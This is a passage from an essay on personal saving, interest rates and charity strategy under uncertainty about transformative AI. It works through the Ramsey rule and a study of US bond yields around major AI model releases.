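| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 10.75 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 18.15 |

If savings would be worth at least the usual amount after a transformation, she should save however likely the transformation is. If they would be worth nothing, she should save only if its chance is below one in three. If they would be worth half as much as spending the money now, the threshold rises to one in two. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 90% may therefore both be right to save, and people who agree on 50% may be right to choose differently if they expect savings to be worth different amounts.

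The choice also depends on how much she has already saved. Suppose transformation would make money worthless. If she has no savings, the first $1,000 might be worth three times as much to her in an ordinary old age as it is now, and she should save it unless transformation is more than 67% likely. If she already has a comfortable pension, another $1,000 might be worth only 1.1 times as much, and a 10% chance of transformation would be enough to make spending better. Someone who expects AI to make money useless should therefore cut back on extra savings long before giving up basic ones.

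The value *v* is also an average over very different futures. If there is a 90% chance that savings would be worth nothing after the transformation and a 10% chance that they would be worth 20, then *v* is 2, so she should save even though the money would probably be useless. *v* measures how much the money benefits her, which may differ greatly from the number of dollars. Shares that rise a thousandfold may add little to her life if everyone is already rich.

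### Whether money will matter

People who say that money won't matter after AGI often mean that saving now to spend then is a bad strategy, not that money will stop existing. AI might kill everyone, or those in power might ignore old property claims. Even if things go well, people might have so much that savings make little difference. Someone who saves half her income today may have to live in a worse home, and if those savings later let her own a whole planet instead of half of one, her life might hardly improve.

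A high chance of extinction counts against saving, because someone who spends her money at least enjoys it before the disaster. So the argument that we should plan for the futures in which people survive, since no plan helps if everyone dies, is only partly right.

A better answer is that some wants are hard to satisfy completely. Money might buy extra centuries of life or a better memory, and it could fund causes that can always use more. World wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so a person with $1 million owns about two billionths of it. If that share somehow carried over to the galaxy, it would be a few hundred stars. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might value the last of those stars as much as the first. All this assumes that property claims survive. The money would also achieve less if richer people with the same aims had already done the most useful things.

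Maresca (2025) models households that save partly because they expect wealth to have strategic value in a world with transformative AI. They accept lower returns on productive capital to gain that advantage. In the model, this expectation could raise interest rates well before any technical breakthrough.

What she owns also matters. A government bond pays a fixed amount, which would be trivial in a vastly richer world. Shares in companies that own data centres or power stations might pay most in that world, if its courts still honoured them. A saver who is unsure can hold some of both to avoid relying on a single guess about *v*. For someone with modest savings, spending everything now makes sense only with a high chance of transformation and considerable confidence that money would then be nearly useless.

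### What interest rates should show

If investors expect AI to transform the world, their decisions about saving should affect interest rates. Economists often describe the connection with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate. *ρ* measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and it includes the chance that they won't be alive. *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

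Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. The real interest rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 31% if growth is 30%. If your income grew by 30% a year, it would be nearly fourteen times as high in ten years. You would have little reason to give up $100 now for $134 then, which is what a 3% loan would pay. At 31%, the loan would pay about $1,490, and you might be willing to lend.

A risk of extinction would also raise interest rates. If investors saw a 5% chance each year that everyone would die, they would want a rate about five percentage points higher. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon, whether wonderful or fatal. The real interest rate on thirty-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Either transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or the market was badly wrong. Anyone who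 believed the market was wrong could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise.

Chow and colleagues have fairly good evidence that growth affects interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) uses inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, and finds that real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. There is much less evidence about extinction. For that, the paper relies on studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi which found that people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. But someone who expects the world to end may still keep some savings, because being wrong would leave her destitute.

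The rule also leaves out uncertainty. Chow and colleagues give a version that includes it, where Var is the variance of growth:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\,\text{Var}$$

Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 2. If investors are certain of 1% growth, the interest rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth on average but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the rate is also 3% (1 + 20 − 18). In the second case, they save more to insure against bad outcomes, which offsets the effect of higher expected growth. A low interest rate can therefore mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that they expect a large change but don't know whether it will be good or bad.

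New products can also weaken the connection. If AI creates new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable to people however rich they become, so they will still want to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth isn't a single thing.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) studies how yields on US government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys one now) changed around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The releases run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Because many fell close together, Andrews and Farboodi estimate the typical change in yields on each day before and after a release, allowing for days that were near several releases.

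Long-term yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall began two or three weeks before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Other news also moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates, with the same number of dates in each year. Over a window of three weeks on either side of a release, fewer than one random set in a hundred produced such an extreme change in ten-year yields. The result was still significant after a correction for testing many different bonds (p = 0.039), but it wasn't significant over a window of six weeks on either side (p = 0.132). Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant.

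They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters' median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress, and didn't change significantly around the others.

The timing suggests that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but the fall in yields is puzzling. If faster AI progress means faster growth, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should rise. In a standard model, the fall would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. Across 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points,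 or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9. Andrews and Farboodi note that these changes seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible, so they consider other explanations.

AI could lower interest rates if its gains go to people who own shares, while those who buy bonds expect to lose income and therefore save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Maresca with a model of this kind, in which the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Rates could also fall if AI makes rich people richer, because they save more of their income than others do. The economist Ricardo Caballero has a model of this effect.

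A third explanation for the falling yields is that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to pay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields may therefore fall even when investors are optimistic about growth. But if investors thought default had become less likely, the price of insurance against it should also have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

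According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Investors may care who will receive the gains from AI as well as how fast it improves, but there are too few releases to be confident of this.

Investment by technology companies gives a more optimistic picture. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending. The spending is evidence of what the firms' managers expect, though they could all be wrong.

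None of this gives the forty-year-old a value for *p*. The price of a bond depends on how much a future dollar would be worth to investors, averaged over every future they consider possible. Her *V* is the same kind of average, so she can't use the price to separate the chance of transformation from the value of money afterwards.

### Strategies for an uncertain break

A charity has a harder choice than a saver, because it must also decide which future to try to influence. It could plan for the futures in which its plans still matter, as JamesÖz suggested to animal advocates. Suppose it thinks transformation is 80% likely, and a campaign would do 100 units of good in an ordinary world but only 5 in a transformed one. The ordinary world then contributes 20 units to the campaign's expected value and the transformed world 4, so it makes sense to plan mainly for the ordinary one.

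But this strategy gives up whatever influence the charity might have where most is at stake. If the transformed world contained a thousand times as many people or animals, even a slight influence on it might matter more than the whole campaign. Planners can also easily make too many assumptions just because their work would be useless without them. If a planner makes three independent assumptions for this reason, each with a 20% chance of being true, she is planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of existing.

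Keeping options open is attractive when a charity expects to learn something soon. Suppose it has to choose between two projects, each worth 3 units under a different view of the future and nothing under the other view. If the views are equally likely, choosing now is worth 1.5 units on average. If the charity will know in a year which view is right, waiting is worth 3 units minus the loss from delay, which includes the help it could have given people or animals in the meantime. Waiting also fails if the evidence arrives after people have stopped needing what the reserved money can buy.

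The charity could instead favour aims that look good on both views, such as curing a painful disease within three years, but it would then give up projects that would be much better if one view were right. It might do better by splitting its money between projects suited to each view. Suppose one project is worth 10 units in an ordinary world and nothing in a transformed one, a second is worth nothing in an ordinary world and 10 in a transformed one, and a third is worth 4 in either. If half the money achieves half the result, splitting it between the first two gives 5 units in either world, compared with 4 from the third.

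The remaining strategy is to work on how the transition goes, for example by funding research on controlling AI or pressing for better safety rules. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts that we are going ahead with AI and urges people to concentrate on doing it well. In reply to Cowen's claim that recent AI progress was unpredictable, it argues that the people who predicted it correctly are worried about control. Their record of predicting what AI could do is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't prove they are right about the danger.

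An advantage of this strategy is that much of the work takes place before the break, while legislators still want votes and companies still want customers, so today's predictive intuitions are some guide to how they will react. But money spent on it can't help people or animals now, and complex cluelessness is a serious problem, since a rule that slows a careful company might help a reckless one. Success is also hard to measure, because if no disaster happens, nobody may know whether the work prevented one. Unlike the saver, who can revise her plan every year as evidence arrives, people who want to influence the transition have to act before it is over.
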